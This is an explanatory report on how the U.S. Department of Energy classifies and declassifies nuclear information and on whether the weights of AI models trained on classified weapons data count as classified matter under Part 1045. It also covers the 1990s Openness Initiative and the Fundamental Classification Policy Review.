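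The reviewers go through the history looking for every classified statement, and a declassifier puts brackets around the text to remove. Part 1045 uses the phrase "line-by-line review" for documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act or through mandatory declassification review. Redacting a copy for any other purpose takes much the same work, because the reviewers have to find each classified statement before they can remove it.

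A word search would not be enough to determine whether a document is classified. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018) helps reviewers in other agencies spot documents that might contain nuclear secrets. It lists words, sites and people connected with the nuclear program, but warns that the list can't be used to determine what is classified. A reviewer who finds one of the words in a relevant context refers the document to someone qualified to decide. In the engineer's history, a search would probably find dozens of listed words in harmless sentences, and it might miss the revealing paragraph if that consists mostly of ordinary numbers.

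The reviewers also have to check whether a reader could work out the removed information from what remains. If they remove the production rate but leave a total and the number of days it took to produce, a reader can calculate the rate by dividing the total by the days. They would need to remove at least one of those figures as well.

The engineer could have made this easier by putting the secret figures in a separate classified addendum. Part 1045 recommends one when it is important to release as much information as possible to the public, or to simplify handling. The main report would still need a review before publication, but the reviewers would not have to delete figures from the middle of an argument.

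Once the secret figures are removed, the public copy must list the person who authorized the declassification, the guide they used and the date. Reviewers cross out the old secrecy markings but leave them legible. A redacted copy must be labeled as redacted, and the complete report remains classified.

When DOE declassifies a whole document, the declassifier has 75 days to notify the document's author or custodian, who must then tell everyone known to hold a copy. Declassification alone does not permit publication, because the document may still contain sensitive unclassified information, such as personal records or a company's trade secrets. Most newly declassified documents that DOE can release go into OpenNet, its public database.

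### Facts that become secret together

Some documents are classified even though every sentence in them is unclassified on its own. Suppose a hospital's operating schedule shows that the patient in room 12 is having heart surgery, and a visitor list shows that Mr. Lee is in room 12. A reader needs both pages to learn that Mr. Lee is having heart surgery.

DOE calls this classification by association. It applies when two or more facts combine in a specific way to make a statement that is classified, or that has a higher classification than any of the facts alone. A derivative classifier can classify a document by association if a guide topic covers the combination. If no topic does, under the 1997 guide only the Director of the Office of Classification can make the decision for RD and FRD. When the document has portion markings, every part of the association must carry the classification of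 the combined statement. In the hospital example, both pages would be marked secret, even though either could safely circulate alone.

Sinkula derives from this a further rule, known at Los Alamos as the Keystone Principle. Nobody may break a classified fact into unclassified pieces to get around its classification, since an author could otherwise reveal the fact by publishing the pieces separately.

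Classification by compilation concerns larger collections. A competitor would learn almost nothing from one receipt for ingredients delivered to a bakery. A complete set for the year shows every ingredient, the quantities and the seasonal changes, and might let the competitor work out the recipes, even though no particular pair of receipts reveals them. Under Part 1045, a large number of often similar items can become classified because their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. A collection of items that are already classified may likewise need a higher classification level than any item in it.

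A derivative classifier can classify a compilation only if a guide topic covers it. Otherwise, the Director of the Office of Classification decides or, for FRD, either the Director or an authorized Defense Department official does. This limit makes sense because almost any large collection is more informative than its parts, and classifiers using their own judgment might disagree widely about when to classify one.

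A document classified by compilation never has portion markings. Part 1045 doesn't give a reason, but either way of marking the bakery's receipts would mislead people. An employee might think it was safe to copy them all if each was marked "U", or might treat a single order for flour as a secret if each was marked "S". DOE also requires the document to state that nobody may use it as a source for classifying another document. Otherwise, a classifier who copied out one receipt could copy the secrecy marking with it.

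Compilations are also harder to redact than associations. Removing one fact may be enough to redact an association, but a reviewer has to remove enough items from a compilation that the remaining ones no longer reveal a secret together. Part 1045 doesn't specify what number or percentage of items to remove.

### When no guide applies

A classifier who can't find a relevant topic may not decide alone whether the information is classified. Guides can't cover everything, and Sinkula warns that information is not unclassified merely because no topic mentions it. Some topics require classifiers to refer certain new developments to headquarters.

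The classifier should also check first whether the information is identical to something that the government has officially released. If it is, a Los Alamos classifier can treat it as unclassified. A statement at a congressional hearing doesn't necessarily count as an official release. If no current guidance exists, the order also lets classifiers use an unclassified topic from a canceled guide, but not a classified one.

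If the question remains open, the classifier asks the local classification office, which may know of another guide. An unresolved case goes to the Director of the Office of Classification, who has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance already classifies the information. If it doesn't, the Director decides whether the information is RD, using the criteria that apply to any new nuclear information, and must report the result within 90 days of receiving the document. DOE then adds the decision to its guides where appropriate, so that later classifiers can look it up.

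Until the Director decides, the document must have at least the protection given to Secret RD, FRD or TFNI, depending on the category it might belong to. The provision on referrals does not cover what happens if the Director misses the 90-day limit, but a late decision would prolong this protection.

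## How models trained on weapons data are held, and whether their weights are classified matter

The weapons laboratories already run AI models on classified networks, and three of the laboratories have trained a model together. Whether a model's weights are classified depends first on whether the model was trained on classified information or only given it in prompts, because prompts don't change the weights.

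### Models that only receive classified prompts

When a scientist gives a chatbot a classified report and asks for a summary, the model's weights do not change. The summary may be classified, though, and the report may remain in a conversation log or in a database that the chatbot searches.

In the best-documented case, classified data seems to reach the model only through prompts. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model. Researchers from Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore share the machine for national security work, such as studying how plutonium ages. The Los Alamos announcement mentions no training on classified data, and OpenAI also describes the project as a deployment of its models for the laboratories to use.

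Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases. These precautions presumably protected the company's property, since the weights held none of the laboratory's data.

If nobody has trained the model since it arrived on the classified network, a reviewer could check the weights without interpreting them. A short program can compare the file with OpenAI's original. If every bit matches, nothing has been added to the file. The drive would still need its own review, because it might also hold logs or notes.

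The same article reports that data from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests are now "training data" for AI that helps Los Alamos check its weapons without exploding them. It doesn't name the model, so it is not good evidence that anyone has changed o3's weights. The phrase could refer to smaller networks that predict physical quantities, or the reporter may have used it loosely. If the phrase is accurate, Los Alamos has weights derived partly from Restricted Data (RD).

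### The model that three laboratories share

Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes a prototype language model called Chandler, which Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built together. Each laboratory has data that it can't easily share with the others, so the researchers used federated learning, in which each laboratory keeps its own data and shares only the model's weights.

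Each laboratory trains its own copy of the model for a while and sends out the resulting weights. Software averages the three sets, returns the result to the laboratories, and starts the next round. In the simplest version, the new value of each weight is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_{\text{Sandia}} + w_{\text{Los Alamos}} + w_{\text{Livermore}}}{3}$$

For example, if a weight starts the round at 0.50 and is 0.56, 0.50 and 0.47 after training at the three laboratories, all three begin the next round with the average, 0.51.

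It is unclear whether the prototype's data were classified. The article describes them as unique, specialized and hard to share, which could also be true of sensitive unclassified data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that funded the project, says training on classified datasets is something NNSA "is going to need". The prototype may therefore have been a trial run on less sensitive data.

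The laboratories' exchange of weights in place of data doesn't show that they consider the weights harmless. All three do classified work for NNSA, and none was releasing the weights to the public. Their executives also signed a memorandum of understanding that covers both data management and the transfer of weights. The researchers plan further work to ensure that the model doesn't memorize or replicate the shared data, so they evidently don't assume that federated learning prevents this.

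The method also creates intermediate files that a reviewer would have to consider. In each round, the difference between the weights a laboratory receives and the weights it sends back depends only on that laboratory's data. This difference therefore reflects those data more directly than the final average does, because the average mixes the contributions of all three laboratories.

### Plans to train on classified data

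In March 2026, Defense Department officials were discussing how AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. An accredited data center would hold both the data and a copy of the model. The department would still own the data, though company staff with clearances might see it in rare cases. The magazine warned that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models.

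The Decoder added that the department planned to begin with unclassified data, and that until then models could read classified data but not learn from them. Later agreements don't show that training has begun. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported on May 1 that seven companies had agreed to deploy their models on the department's classified networks, the same kind of use as o3's at Los Alamos.

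Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments are usually National Security Information (NSI), so Part 1045 would not normally apply to a model trained on them. If the training data also included even a few documents about where the United States deploys nuclear weapons, Part 1045 could apply, because the weights might retain Formerly Restricted Data (FRD).

NNSA (2026) announced on June 30 that it had set up a cloud computing environment for Secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services. This environment could give the laboratories a shared place to train or store models, but its existence doesn't show that they have used it that way.

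### DOE's AI policy

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), approved on December 29, sets rules for AI that produces text, code, images and similar content. Staff must follow the markings and security controls on any data they use to train a model, write a prompt or create an output. They must also document their data sources, and DOE must control who can use or fine-tune a model according to how sensitive the data are. If a model unexpectedly produces controlled information, staff must follow the existing procedures for data spills.

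Anyone unsure whether information is classified must consult a derivative classifier, a classification officer or another classification expert before entering it into a model. If none is available, the policy directs staff to the chief AI officer or the chief information security officer. Neither position carries authority to classify RD under Part 1045, so these officers might give sensible advice but could not make a valid RD classification decision.

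The consultation rule covers information that goes into a model. The policy has no equivalent rule for the trained weights, and it doesn't specify whether a marking on the training data also applies to the weights. The access rule comes closest because it ties control of the model to the sensitivity of the data, but a file can have restricted access without being classified.

The policy probably doesn't apply to a weapons model in any case. It excludes AI used for basic or applied research and AI used as part of a national security system, a term that generally covers government computers holding classified information. It also leaves contractors' use of AI under existing rules, and contractors run all three weapons laboratories.

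### Network rules for weapons data

One such rule is the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), also called Order 452.8A, which on August 5 replaced a 2011 order. It covers RD and FRD about nuclear weapons, and it applies to contractors when DOE writes it into their contracts. Such data may exist only on networks that limit each user to information they are cleared for and need to know. A person must need the specific information, not just weapons data in general.

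An administrator can give one engineer access to 12 reports in a folder and another access to 40, but a model trained on all the reports can't easily be divided this way. DOE's lower clearance, called L, allows a person with a need to know to see Confidential RD and Secret FRD, but not Secret RD. If a laboratory trained one model on all three, someone with an L clearance could read many of the training documents but might receive Secret RD when using the model. The laboratory would have to limit the model to people cleared for all the training documents, or train separate models for different groups.

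Some weapons data also belong to special need-to-know categories called Sigmas. Sigma 20, for example, concerns improvised nuclear devices. Order 452.8A bars Sigma data from SIPRNet, the Defense Department's Secret-level network, so a model that retained any would have to stay off that network too. (The order also abolished Sigma 18, which had covered weapon design codes.)

The order contains no marking rule specific to weights, but several of its general rules would affect training. Staff must review newly created or modified weapons data for Sigma content, and each round of fine-tuning would produce a modified file. They must also keep extra copies and obsolete material to a minimum. Developers commonly save many versions of a model during training so that they can restart after a failure, and this rule would give a laboratory reason to destroy most of them afterward.

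All these rules apply to the weights only if the weights contain weapons data. The order gives no test for deciding whether they do, so that question falls under Part 1045.

### What Part 1045 implies for a weight file

A weight file is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information. Being matter isn't enough, since a file of random numbers would be matter too. The eCFR text of Part 1045 doesn't define "contains" or "reveals".

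"Contain" and "reveal" have different ordinary meanings. A sealed envelope contains a letter without revealing it, while a table of totals and dates can reveal a production rate that isn't listed in it. Weights might contain a memorized passage that almost no prompt would bring out, or let a user obtain a number that was in none of the training documents. Part 1045 doesn't specify how hard a fact must be to extract before a file no longer "reveals" it, or whether a file "contains" something that nobody can recover.

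Another definition gives some support to treating weights like the documents used to train them. Part 1045 defines a source document as one whose classified information an author has put into new matter, including by generating it "in new form", and weights are certainly a new form. But the definition applies only if classified information passed into the new matter, so a reviewer would still have to find out whether it had.

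Classification by compilation may fit some models better. A model trained on thousands of unclassified laboratory reports might produce answers that no single report contains. Compilations also have no portion markings, so it wouldn't matter that weights can't be divided into paragraphs. However, a compilation is a collection of pieces of information, and weights may hold only patterns drawn from those pieces.

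Marking the file would be easier than deciding whether to mark it. Part 1045 allows some flexibility in marking special formats such as flash drives and tapes, as long as both the person holding the object and the person using its contents know that it contains RD. A laboratory could label the drive, put the classification in the file name, and display a warning whenever someone opens the model.

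The rule on output from classified computers might force a laboratory to decide whether a model's weights are classified. A weight file produced by training on a classified computer is arguably output of that computer. Such output needs review unless it is a final product that has been reviewed and marked, or a properly marked working paper. A laboratory could therefore keep a new model as a working paper at first, under the same limits as a draft report. (For the review procedure, the rule cites the regulation's list of definitions, apparently by mistake.)

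Once those limits ran out, a classifier would have to review the model and, if no guidance applied, refer it to the Director of the Office of Classification. A laboratory that kept using a model would eventually need a decision on whether the weights are classified, even if it never wanted to publish them, unless it retrained the model often enough to keep restarting the 180-day limit on working papers. DOE may already have made such a decision in a classified guide.

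DOE could also adapt its procedures without amending Part 1045. An agency can ask the Director to approve an alternative procedure that meets the intent of an existing one. The Defense Department, for example, could propose its own way of labeling model files. The Director's power to approve alternatives covers only procedural rules, so the Director could not use it to change the meaning of "contains or reveals".

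### Three readings of "contains or reveals"

Officials could interpret "classified matter" in at least three ways. Under an inheritance reading, a model's weights take the highest classification of anything in its training data. Under an extraction reading, the weights are classified only if somebody can get classified information out of them. Under an output reading, only the model's answers can be classified.

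The readings give different results for the same models:

| Model | Inheritance | Extraction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model that has only received classified prompts | Weights unclassified | Weights unclassified | Weights unclassified |
| Trained on RD, but testers recover none | Weights classified | Weights unclassified | Weights unclassified |
| Trained on RD, and testers recover a weapon dimension | Weights classified | Weights classified | Only the answer classified |
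| Trained on public data, but testers obtain RD | Weights unclassified | Weights classified | Only the answer classified |

The inheritance reading is the most cautious, and it is easy to apply because an official would need only a list of the training documents and their markings. It also resembles DOE's treatment of reports, which take the highest level and category found anywhere in them. The best argument for it is that a public release is permanent, and it may be impossible to prove that a large network does not retain a particular fact.

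But Part 1045 classifies matter for what it contains or reveals, regardless of what its author has read. A physicist who has read secret reports can still write an unclassified textbook, because DOE judges the textbook by its contents. Suppose a laboratory uses scanned weapons reports to train a small network that detects whether a page is upside down. The weights probably retain nothing about weapons, yet the inheritance reading would make them Secret RD until DOE declassified the reports. That reading would also fail to classify the model in the last row of the table, because its training data was unclassified.

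The extraction reading handles both of those models sensibly. It also fits current practice, because reviewers already ask whether a reader could work out a missing figure from the rest of a report. And it focuses on the harm the Atomic Energy Act is meant to prevent, since publishing a file shouldn't help anyone build a weapon if nobody can obtain a secret from it.

Showing that nobody can extract a secret from a model is much harder than showing that one group of testers couldn't. Testers might fail because the secret is absent, or because they lacked the right prompt or technique, which somebody might find after the release. The reading also strips the word "contains" of most of its meaning. An encrypted drive full of weapons reports still contains the reports, even if a thief who lacks the key can't read them, and DOE would be very unlikely to publish the drive because a thief had failed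 to read it.

The one good argument for the output reading is that using a tool for classified work doesn't make the tool classified. If an engineer calculates a weapon's yield on a pocket calculator, the notes are secret but the calculator isn't, because the engineer supplied the secret figures. This is a reasonable way to think about o3 at Los Alamos if the laboratory has only given it prompts.

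A model trained on classified information is like a magnetic tape. People need a machine to read either one, but Part 1045 still names tapes among the things that staff must mark. Somebody who took the weights could also generate as many answers as they liked without DOE review. If only outputs could be classified, a laboratory could publish weights that reliably reproduced a classified drawing on request, which would defeat the purpose of reviewing matter before release.

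The text therefore gives little support to the output reading for models trained on RD. Before a review, it supports something like inheritance, because staff must protect unreviewed matter at the highest level and category it might contain. To release the weights, DOE would need to determine what they contain or reveal. Failed attempts at extraction would be relevant evidence, but "contains" probably requires more, such as a record of the training documents and a convincing explanation of why the weights could not have retained the classified information in them.

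### Public data and the *Progressive* case

Zhang and Henderson argue that models trained on public data might be "born secret". In effect, they apply the extraction reading to openly released weights and the output reading to privately held ones. Their main legal support is the government's 1979 case against *The Progressive*.

The government argued that Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article was dangerous because it explained "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Zhang and Henderson reason that a language model might likewise combine public facts into an explanation of how to build a weapon. That explanation could communicate RD even if the developer had never had access to a classified document.

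The Act punishes anyone who communicates RD with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that the data will be used to injure it. In Zhang and Henderson's account, the judge appeared to assume this reason to believe once the government had shown that the information was potentially harmful. They argue that a court could treat an AI developer the same way, especially one that had publicly warned that its models might contribute to nuclear risks. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction against someone about to violate the Act, so the government might try to stop a release before anyone downloaded the weights.

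The case is a fairly weak precedent for this. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that it isn't binding, and the appeals court never ruled on it. The government had Morland's article and could identify the passages it objected to. With a model, officials would first have to obtain a dangerous answer, and the developer could argue that an expert tester's prompts had supplied the missing idea. Even if the answer was RD, a court would still have to decide whether the weights contained or revealed it.

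Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and a clear procedure that smaller developers can use. They also propose evaluating open models for embedded secrets, and evaluating AI systems that might reconstruct secrets through autonomous research. Part 1045 is an awkward fit for these research systems because a system that searches the web and runs its own calculations might arrive at a classified figure that its weights never held. A review of the weights alone could miss that danger.

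They also doubt that restricting information will remain the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets. Limits on later steps toward a weapon might then matter more. This is a reasonable argument for changing the law, but until Congress changes it, DOE has to decide which models the current law covers.

### How privacy and copyright law treat weights

Other areas of law have already had to decide whether a model contains its training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, either directly from the model or through queries, is insignificant given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. This test is close to the extraction reading, but it limits how much effort counts. Two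 courts reached different results on copyright in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that a model's weights contained copies of German song lyrics because simple prompts could reproduce them. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy because they did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025.

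The two courts had different laws and different evidence, since the Munich court had recognizable lyrics in the model's answers. Neither decision would bind DOE, and copyright is an imperfect comparison because it protects the way an author expresses something. A model could still reveal RD by paraphrasing a weapons report, even though paraphrasing a song might avoid infringing copyright. The privacy opinion is a closer match because personal data, like nuclear secrets, remain protected when someone rewords them. Its standard of reasonably likely means may be too lenient for weapons information, since a foreign government would have the money and motive to try methods few people would use to find a stranger's address.

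## The Openness Initiative and the Fundamental Classification Policy Review

In the 1990s, DOE reconsidered nearly its whole list of nuclear secrets. It made public a great deal about the history and size of the US nuclear program, but very little about how to design a weapon. That review is a precedent for a laboratory hoping that DOE will declassify the facts behind its model.

### The 1992 study

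The Department of Energy's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001) describes most declassification decisions before then as ad hoc responses to the needs of the weapons complex. These decisions emphasized basic science until the mid-1950s and commercial uses of nuclear energy after that. The Cold War limited releases about weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. Nobody had reviewed the whole list of classified information since 1946, when a committee under Richard Tolman of the California Institute of Technology decided which results of the wartime bomb project could become public.

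DOE's Office of Declassification finished an internal *Classification Policy Study* in July 1992, seven months after the Soviet Union dissolved. It examined the purpose of nuclear secrecy, the flaws in the current system and ways to improve it. The Federation of American Scientists considers it perhaps the most thoughtful and self-critical study of classification by any government agency. Many of its findings concerned problems that only Congress could fix, by amending the Atomic Energy Act. It also recommended a fundamental review of the secrets themselves, which DOE began almost three years later.

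### What O'Leary released

Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's first Secretary of Energy, announced the Openness Initiative on December 7, 1993, and released some old secrets the same day. According to *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993), an article by the press freedom group RCFP, the government had conducted 204 secret underground nuclear tests between 1963 and 1990, 36 of which accidentally released radioactive particles into the atmosphere. The government was also storing 33.5 metric tons of plutonium in six states. Other releases covered fusion energy research and the mercury used in making weapons.

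The secret tests made up about a fifth of all US tests. O'Leary (1993) explained in *Openness* that the government had kept them secret so that the Russians would not know to monitor them. That reason no longer applied after the Cold War. O'Leary called the day's release a first installment.

The second came on June 27, 1994. The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Hears Calls for Openness Loud and Clear* reports 119 new declassification decisions, covering the amount and location of the country's highly enriched uranium, more data on tests, and some figures on the size of the weapons stockpile up to 1961.

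In December 1994 DOE published a list of all US nuclear tests, and Russia responded in July 1996 with its first report on Soviet tests. DOE's *Responsible Openness* (1997), a report by an outside advisory panel, cites this exchange as evidence that American openness encourages other countries to follow. It also mentions French and British concerns about parts of the initiative.

At a later press conference, on December 22, 1997, DOE put more than 270,000 pages about its Hanford plutonium plant online. DOE's *Openness Press Conference Fact Sheets* (1997) explain why so many seemingly harmless documents had been secret. Many contained figures that a reader could use to estimate how much plutonium Hanford had made. Once DOE declassified the total, reviewers no longer had that reason to withhold the documents, but it took a few more years and a large declassification program at the site to release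 them.

### The National Research Council's criticisms

O'Leary had also asked for an independent assessment. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) praised the initiative but found that DOE had long favored secrecy in doubtful cases. Officials had good reason to do so, because a mistaken release might be impossible to reverse, while they faced little penalty for keeping a harmless fact classified.

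DOE estimated that the classification system directly cost it nearly $100 million a year. The council thought the indirect costs, in lost productivity and accountability, were probably several times larger. DOE was creating classified documents faster than it was releasing old ones. By its own very uncertain estimate, it held roughly 280 million classified pages. Reviewing them by the usual methods would have taken almost 9,000 person-years, at about 31,000 pages per reviewer per year.

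The National Research Council's committee mainly advised protecting less information and protecting it better, which it called building "high fences around narrow areas". The committee said that anyone who wanted to classify information should have to justify it, and that information should be classified only if the damage from releasing it would clearly outweigh both the public benefit of release and the cost of secrecy. It also recommended a binding regulation to prevent abuses, a board of outside advisers, and markings showing which parts of a document were classified.

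Some of the advice was against release. During the Cold War, DOE had worried less about protecting old weapon designs, because the Soviet Union already had better ones. But a country or terrorist group trying to build its first bomb might find an old, simple design more useful than a modern one. Old designs had therefore become more sensitive after the Cold War, while the size of the US plutonium stockpile had become less sensitive.

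In one example from 1991, international inspectors found that Iraq was enriching uranium with a technique based on American machines from the 1940s. The nuclear powers had long considered the technique obsolete. Iraqi engineers tried to improve some of the key parts, failed, and went back to the American design.

The council also warned that shortening the list of secrets would not by itself release any documents. DOE already treated all information about environmental, health and safety effects as unclassified in principle, but much of it was in documents that might also contain weapons secrets, so someone still had to review each document.

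### How the review worked

The Fundamental Classification Policy Review began on March 16, 1995, under Albert Narath, then president of Sandia National Laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Appendix A to the Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) reprints the review's instructions. DOE wanted about 50 experts, mostly from its own weapons complex, to decide within a year which information still needed protection. DOE later counted more than 80 participants.

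They divided the work among seven groups:

- weapon science
- weapon design
- weaponization, which covers the features that make a weapon safe and usable
- weapon production and military use
- production of nuclear materials
- military reactors
- safeguards and security

The working groups divided about 50 headquarters classification guides among themselves, and their conclusions would also affect about 800 local ones. Together the guides contained thousands of topics. All members held security clearances because they could not discuss most of the topics without revealing secrets to one another. DOE deliberately assigned some subjects to more than one group.

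The public could comment on the review but could not see the classified information it covered. DOE held open meetings, sent out questionnaires and published a draft report in February 1996. The Department of Energy's *Office of Nonproliferation and National Security; Fundamental Classification Policy Review* (1996), the notice announcing the draft, gave people three weeks to respond.

The Department of Energy's *Appendix B to the Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) recorded 768 comments on more than 40 subjects. About 31 percent concerned access to information, including slow replies to requests. Most people who commented on weapon designs wanted them to stay secret. Some commenters objected that DOE had filled the groups with insiders, and one complained that "the fox is guarding the chickens". The worry was reasonable, although it would have been hard to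 find people outside the weapons complex who knew enough to judge the topics.

### The test for each topic

The review's final report, the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), is dated January 15, nine months later than planned. It proposed replacing DOE's existing policy, which tried to balance four aims, including national defense and the sharing of technology. Classification would instead rest on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security and no other reason." Officials should release a fact if they could not identify a risk in doing so, and nobody would have to show that releasing it was useful.

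The group added 20 other principles. For example, obsolete technology may still need protection because terrorists could use it.

For each weapons topic, the experts considered whether disclosure would significantly help a country or terrorist group build a nuclear weapon, help an existing nuclear power improve its weapons, or expose a weakness in US weapons. They followed a decision chart, but it didn't produce an automatic answer. The report advised using experienced judgment at each step and erring on the side of protection. That advice was more cautious than the National Research Council's, and it is in tension with the review's own principle that secrecy needs an identifiable reason.

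They also considered whether secrecy could work, using three categories that the report took from the classification expert Arvin Quist. Nobody can work out a shipping date from the laws of physics, so the government can keep it secret as long as nobody leaks or steals it. But any skilled scientist with the right equipment can measure a property of plutonium. A manufacturing method falls in between, because another country might find the same method, find a different one that works as well, or search for years without success. For facts of nature and manufacturing methods, the experts could ask how much time and money an adversary would need to discover them independently.

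The experts applied this reasoning to very different subjects:

| Information | Proposal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Army's discontinued nuclear power program | Release all of it | The Army no longer had such plants, and little would be revealed about naval reactors |
| Production and dismantlement of a retired weapon type | Release once dismantlement is complete | The weapons no longer add to military strength |
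| Total US stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium | Release | The surplus was so large that the totals revealed little |
| Total US stock of tritium, a gas used in weapons | Keep secret | The country had stopped making it in 1988, and a future shortage might expose a weakness |
| Detailed drawings and dimensions of weapon parts | Keep secret | They would help others to build or improve a weapon |

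Some decisions to release information depended on whether related information was still secret. For example, sailors who sleep near nuclear weapons receive a small dose of radiation from them. DOE already allowed the Navy to publish a single maximum dose at a given distance, but not how the dose varied with direction, because that could reveal which way the warhead was facing. The group proposed releasing the detailed doses only for weapons whose orientation was no longer secret.

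In other cases, the group recommended releasing a less precise fact. For example, if the exact amount of plutonium in a weapon had to stay secret, DOE could publish an upper limit so that people could estimate the environmental damage from an accident.

### How many topics changed

The final report recommended declassification actions on 62 topics and stronger protection for 137. It doesn't give the number of topics examined or left unchanged, but the guides contained thousands, so the great majority must have stayed as they were. The Navy and DOE's naval reactor laboratories separately reviewed a guide with about 600 topics and recommended declassifying or downgrading 21 items.

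The number of proposed releases varies by source. The advisory panel counted more than 100 technical areas in August 1997, DOE referred to about 70 that December, and DOE's annual report for 2000 listed 72. The same changes may have been grouped differently, and some proposals may have changed during negotiations with other agencies. Outsiders can't reconcile the figures because the Department of Energy's *Appendix J to the Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), which summarizes the proposed releases, is classified.

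The weapon design group recommended little change except in what DOE could say about the materials in weapons. For example, many documents about waste were classified because they revealed that a certain material was used at a certain plant. DOE expected that declassifying such connections would let it declassify many documents that contained no other secrets.

### The advisory panel's criticisms

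The advisory panel, chaired by the lawyer Richard Meserve, gave its report to O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, in August 1997, before DOE had carried out most of the changes. The panel called the review group extraordinarily knowledgeable and its proposals sweeping, and urged DOE to act on them promptly. Narath was a member of the panel, so its praise wasn't entirely independent, but most of the other members came from outside DOE and its contractors.

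The panel was more critical of DOE's ability to carry out the proposals. A new policy would have no effect until DOE revised the guides that classifiers used. Headquarters made the policy, but field offices and contractors had to do most of the work and pay for it from budgets meant for other things. The panel called this an "unfunded mandate". Most field offices had submitted plans for a large review of old records, but only a few had found the money to begin in earnest. Headquarters had 26 people who could declassify RD documents, down from 35.

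DOE also didn't know what records it had. The Department of Energy panel reported that the department held about 6.75 billion pages, most of them unclassified. It often could not find the ones people asked for, so even unclassified records could be unavailable to the public. The panel blamed a culture of secrecy as well as poor record-keeping, and recommended judging staff and contractors partly on their openness.

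Peña promised action in September 1997. By December DOE had assigned its chief information officer to the Deputy Secretary to improve its records, and it planned to have the panel keep monitoring progress. On December 22 Peña signed the original Part 1045, from which the current classification criteria developed. DOE officials said they had chosen a regulation so that the department would find it hard to abandon openness later. The regulation only partly achieved this, since the 2018 revision removed the advisory panel and the annual report.

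### What DOE adopted

On the day Peña signed the regulation, DOE and the Defense Department announced an agreement on how to handle the review's recommendations. DOE said it would announce the specific declassifications only after issuing new guidance, as the panel had advised.

By the end of 2000, the 72 proposed declassifications stood as follows:

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Completely implemented | 45 |
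| Approved, with new guides still being published | 18 |
| Still under review by other agencies | 5 |
| Canceled or removed | 4 |

DOE and the other agencies had approved seven-eighths of the proposals, but fully implementing 45 of them had taken almost four years from the final report. In 1996 DOE had expected the whole process to take about one year.

The proposals approved in 2000 were fairly narrow. One allowed DOE to reveal which weapons had a core made only of plutonium. Another released some scientific principles of shielding against X-rays, partly because private companies were already advertising their expertise online. According to DOE, both departed from the presumptions in Part 1045, so officials could still release information despite the presumptions when they had a good reason.

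The review's six general recommendations had much less success. Three would have required Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act:

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Make information RD only if the Secretary designates it | The Act still covers "all data" on the listed subjects |
| Let DOE reclassify information it has already declassified | Congress later allowed a narrower change, the return of weapon design information from FRD to RD |
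| Allow FRD to become NSI, and stop using the FRD category | FRD still exists |
| Mark the secret portions of new RD documents | Part 1045 still requires a marking only on the title |
| Limit special controls on unclassified nuclear information to security matters | DOE revised its order in 2000, with few substantive changes |
| Protect the 137 most sensitive topics more strictly | DOE and the Defense Department chose a narrower, cheaper plan |

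The Department of Energy report argued that officials were timid about declassifying information partly because they could not take it back. In the 1950s, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission released nearly everything about extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, and later officials worried that this could help other countries make bombs. The advisory panel also supported abolishing the "born secret" rule and the Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) category, but advised the Secretary to wait for a suitable moment to ask Congress.

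After the review, DOE experts identified about 65 topics in the main weapons policy guide as the most sensitive. One option for protecting them better was to raise them to Top Secret. The Department of Defense and Department of Energy's *Report of the Joint Policy Group for the Protection of Nuclear Weapons* (2000) rejected this because it would have been expensive and disruptive. Los Alamos alone had an estimated 5,000 people with access to RD.

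The joint group instead proposed a new need-to-know category, Sigma 16, for specific kinds of document, such as complete engineering drawings of a weapon's nuclear parts. It could also cover documents that combined enough design information to give "comprehensive insight into nuclear weapon capabilities". This last criterion is closer to the problem a trained model poses than the review's lists of topics are, because it depends on what a whole document reveals. However, officials from both departments would have had to examine each document proposed for the category, and the plan would have determined only how to protect it, not whether to release it.

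### What the yearly counts measure

DOE counts a "declassification action" each time it changes its policy so that a specific fact is no longer secret. Its chart of actions per year shows a significant increase in 1998, which DOE attributes to the review. The pace then seems to have slowed. A DOE weekly report counted 11 new declassifications between December 1999 and the January 2001 edition of DOE's cumulative list.

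The counts are only a rough measure. The chart's scale stops at 70 actions a year, but O'Leary announced 119 decisions on one day in 1994, so DOE must have counted them differently at different times. The actions also vary greatly in importance. DOE pointed out in the 2002 edition of the list that a single action can free many documents.

In April 2000, for example, DOE declassified the fact that the first atomic bomb tested and the one dropped on Nagasaki each had 32 detonators. This allowed photographs, models and videotapes to go back on public display.

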